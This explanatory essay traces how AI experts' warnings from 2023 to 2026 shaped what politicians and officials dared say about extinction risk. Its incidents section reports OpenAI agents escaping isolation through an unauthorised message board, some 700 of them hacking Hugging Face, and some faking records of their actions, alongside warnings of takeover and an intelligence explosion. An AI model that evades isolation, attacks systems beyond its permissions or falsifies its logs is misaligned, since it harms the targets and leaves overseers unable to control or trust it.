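On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it.

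Leaders responded quickly. Within days Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. On 1 June President Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that some scientists he had met were very worried that AI could overtake human thinking and planning. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", which If Anyone Builds It reproduces. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the experts' statement in full in her annual address that September. Sunak quoted it in October, but added that people needn't lose sleep over the risk.

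Von der Leyen fits the expected pattern best. She had said little in public about extinction before, and when she raised it, she used the experts' words. But she spoke 15 weeks after the statement, which is a long time to wait if she was looking for cover. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement, and the official account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. Biden cited his own conversation with scientists.

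OpenAI had also released GPT-4 that March, an open letter the same month had called for a six-month pause, and Hinton had left Google at the start of May. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. That interpretation would have been harder to make two weeks later, when Altman and hundreds of others had signed a statement that explicitly warned of extinction.

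Everyone who quoted the statement in these examples was a leader with no supervisor to appraise them. A civil servant would benefit a step later, when she could quote her own prime minister. In June 2023, Britain appointed Ian Hogarth, whose phrase "God-like AI" had annoyed critics, to chair its AI taskforce. But he was an investor from outside government, so his appointment doesn't show that a mid-career official could have used the phrase safely.

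### A call for prohibition in October 2025

American legislators were discussing superintelligence openly before the next major statement. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which members asked questions that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall, a witness, that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Rep. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Both attributed the alarming idea to the testimony, so a single witness can apparently make it somewhat safer for legislators to raise the subject.

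The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and retired Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. These are strong names for an officer or diplomat to cite when raising AGI scenarios.

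Serving officials don't seem to have quoted the 2025 statement much. One likely reason is that it called for a ban that the White House opposed, so quoting it with approval meant endorsing that ban. An official could quote the 2023 sentence and still oppose every proposed AI law. Nearly a year after the 2025 statement, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* used it mainly as the source of a definition.

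### The warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, statements, accidents and political responses came so close together that their order matters:

| Date | Statements | Incidents and evidence | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems | House members of both parties introduce a bill on audits |
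| 26 August | | Independent researchers publish a review of the OpenAI break-in | |
| 3–11 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | | Sanders proposes a ban; a letter urges the House speaker to cancel a recess |
| 12–14 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | | The speaker and the president reject the idea |
| 15–16 September | Hinton briefs Congress | | Ten House members ask for legislation |
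| 23–29 September | More scientists warn of an "intelligence explosion" | | Sanders presents his ban; Trump signs a voluntary accord |

The employees' letter seems to have had little direct effect in Congress. Sanger and Volz report that more than 1,300 computer scientists deliberately echoed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt when they asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. But press accounts of the main congressional letters and bills that followed don't mention lawmakers citing the employees' letter. The House bill came before the letter; *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it on 23 July.

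Coxon's resignation on 8 September seems to have had more effect. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Sanger and Volz write that Democrats and some Republicans were "jolted out of their lethargy". On 11 September Axios reported on a letter urging Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the House's recess because of AI.

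The break-ins had been public for more than a month by then, so the timing suggests that the personal warnings had an effect of their own. But Congress is usually away in August, and Coxon resigned the day after Labor Day, just when lawmakers normally return, so some of them may have been responding late to the summer's news.

On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later Sanders told an audience in Washington that society shouldn't let developers keep improving their products if company leaders admit they are losing control of them, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited both the cyberattacks and "growing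 warnings from leaders and researchers" at the companies. In the outlet's paraphrase, he thought these meant the risks were no longer science fiction.

Beyer therefore acted as the theory predicts, except that he hadn't been silent before. He led the letter from ten House members, at least six of whom had sat on the House's AI task force in 2024. The statements may have made these members bolder or won them a larger audience, but the members were already among the most likely to speak.

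Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September, at Sanders's invitation. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that he told them they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and compared the summer's break-in to a "little Chernobyl". Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Rep. Ted Lieu afterwards described recent events as a science-fiction scenario that had really happened, and that Sanders spoke of a growing sense of urgency among members. Both politicians had discussed the danger before the briefing. Sanders kept citing Hinton, and in late November he used the concern of leading scientists to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

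The briefing had another new element besides Hinton's reputation. The announced speakers also included Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). A senator who left worried could have been responding to either of them.

### The president disagrees

Two days before Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he worried about not winning the AI race. He still dismissed the fears after the essay. On 14 September he called them a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

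Johnson told CNN that Congress was less qualified than the companies to write rules, and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The House then left for its election recess a day early. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

Members of both parties had seen the same incidents and heard the same scientists, but Republicans also had a president who dismissed the danger. Three of the ten House members who asked for legislation were Republicans. Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended Hinton's briefing, according to an NBC report cited by Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. This would make sense if a president's view counts for more than a scientist's. But Republicans are also warier of regulation in general, and a socialist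 senator sent the invitations.

Trump's position moved a little. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

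The accord is mixed evidence. Amodei had asked for independent evaluators, and two weeks later the president endorsed outside auditors, so the industry's appeal may have had some influence. But the White House chose a remedy that left the companies largely in charge, and Trump did not withdraw his view of the extinction warnings. An official could cite the accord in a memo about auditing or preventing accidental hacking, but nothing in the president's remarks would support a page on human extinction.

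### Bills to pause AI or ban superintelligence

The most drastic proposal came from Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

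The bill's summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more strictly, as AI that outperforms people across most domains. A company could comply with the ban under one definition and violate it under the other.

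The sponsors gave somewhat different reasons at different times. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill to 3 September and reports that Sanders's office called it necessary because AI systems had escaped their controls. When he and Casar formally presented it on 23 September, Sanders said that "scientists have been clear" about the threat to humanity, and Casar said that "experts are warning" of countless deaths. Coxon, Amodei and Hinton had all spoken between those dates. It therefore seems that the incidents prompted the bill and the experts helped its sponsors describe the danger more starkly. This was only a change of emphasis, since the later press release still mentioned hacking.

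AI company employees' support for the bill was more visible than their influence on earlier ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Casar can now quote people who build the systems when a colleague thinks the bill is far-fetched.

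Other members wanted less. The July House bill would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. None of these proposals had become law by late November. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for both a pause and a ban, and asked "how many more of the engineers and scientists" would have to warn Congress before it acted.

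Supporters of drastic measures still expected mockery. Sanders told reporters that he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a grandfather who was asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Bannon, who wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, told his audience, "We're not doomers." Neither man was risking a promotion, since Sanders was 85 and Bannon held no office.

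### The defence press moves first

By the autumn, writers on defence were treating superintelligence as a practical matter. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, published in a defence journal in late September, Gettel (2026) presented the date of AGI as something governments should estimate in order to prepare. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. A Pentagon analyst could raise the subject with her supervisor by forwarding that article without comment.

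Defence officials were more guarded in public. At a Washington cybersecurity conference in September, speakers discussed AI on nearly every panel but said little about slowing it down. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, talked about keeping AI away from adversaries but didn't directly address the agents that had broken into other networks. In October and November, the Pentagon's announcements were mostly about adopting AI and using the department's new name. It is hard to find a serving defence official who warned on the record in those months that AI might escape human control.

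On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence analyst with evidence of loss of control can now take it to senior officials whose job includes AI. Whether analysts feel safe doing so probably depends on how Clayton treats the first person who brings him bad news.

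### Incidents and faster progress

The break-ins are the strongest rival explanation for the change in Congress. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. Some agents faked records of their actions, and OpenAI took about a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

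When the ten House members wrote to their leaders on 15 September, they relied mainly on this evidence. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* quotes them on "warning shots" and the independent review, and none of the quotes appeal to Hinton or an open letter. They had good reason to take this approach, because a sceptic can dismiss a scientist's estimate as a guess but would need another way to explain 700 agents attacking a company.

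AI was also improving quickly, which could have changed the minds of experts and officials at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes forecasters shortening their timelines in November after a METR report. Paul Christiano, once the head of safety at the government's AI institute, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months and called for a pause. On 28 September, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) had reported a warning from leading AI scientists about a rapid intelligence explosion. An official who speaks up the week after such a warning may be quoting the scientists, or may have reached the same conclusion by watching the same systems improve.

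Politicians also had electoral reasons to speak about AI, and a candidate who expects voters to reward concern doesn't need scientists' backing to raise it. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, and California's, Gavin Newsom, both possible presidential candidates, took up AI regulation within days of each other in September.

### When company heads agree

An endorsement from a company head should help protect the analyst against ridicule. Her deputy secretary can't easily call a slowdown a crank's idea when Amodei, Altman and Musk all support one. But he may think the idea came from the companies. Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. David Sacks described Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation meant to bring about onerous regulation.

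Critics of the industry had the opposite suspicion. Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats, AI safety groups and Anthropic feared that the Senate talks OpenAI favoured would let the industry police itself. An official who quoted Altman could therefore seem too strict to one colleague and too lenient to another.

An invented example shows why a company head's warning may change few minds. Suppose the deputy secretary thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. He thinks a chief executive would call for a slowdown 80% of the time if the danger were serious, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because rules might hurt the company's competitors. The call should raise his estimate only to 25%. Suppose he also thinks a given researcher would resign in protest 8% of the time if the danger were serious and 2% of the time if it weren't.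 Her resignation alone should raise his estimate from 20% to 50%. But a large laboratory will have a few resignations even if the danger isn't serious, so he should consider how many researchers leave, not only the one in the news.

The analyst has to consider her reader when choosing whom to quote. Amodei would be a poor choice in an administration that distrusts Anthropic. Musk is close to the president but owns a competing AI company. Hinton has left the industry, though a sceptic could still call his estimate a guess. The independent review of the Hugging Face attack is probably the safest choice for her deputy secretary, but it doesn't mention a million programmers, so she would still have to argue for that part of the page herself.
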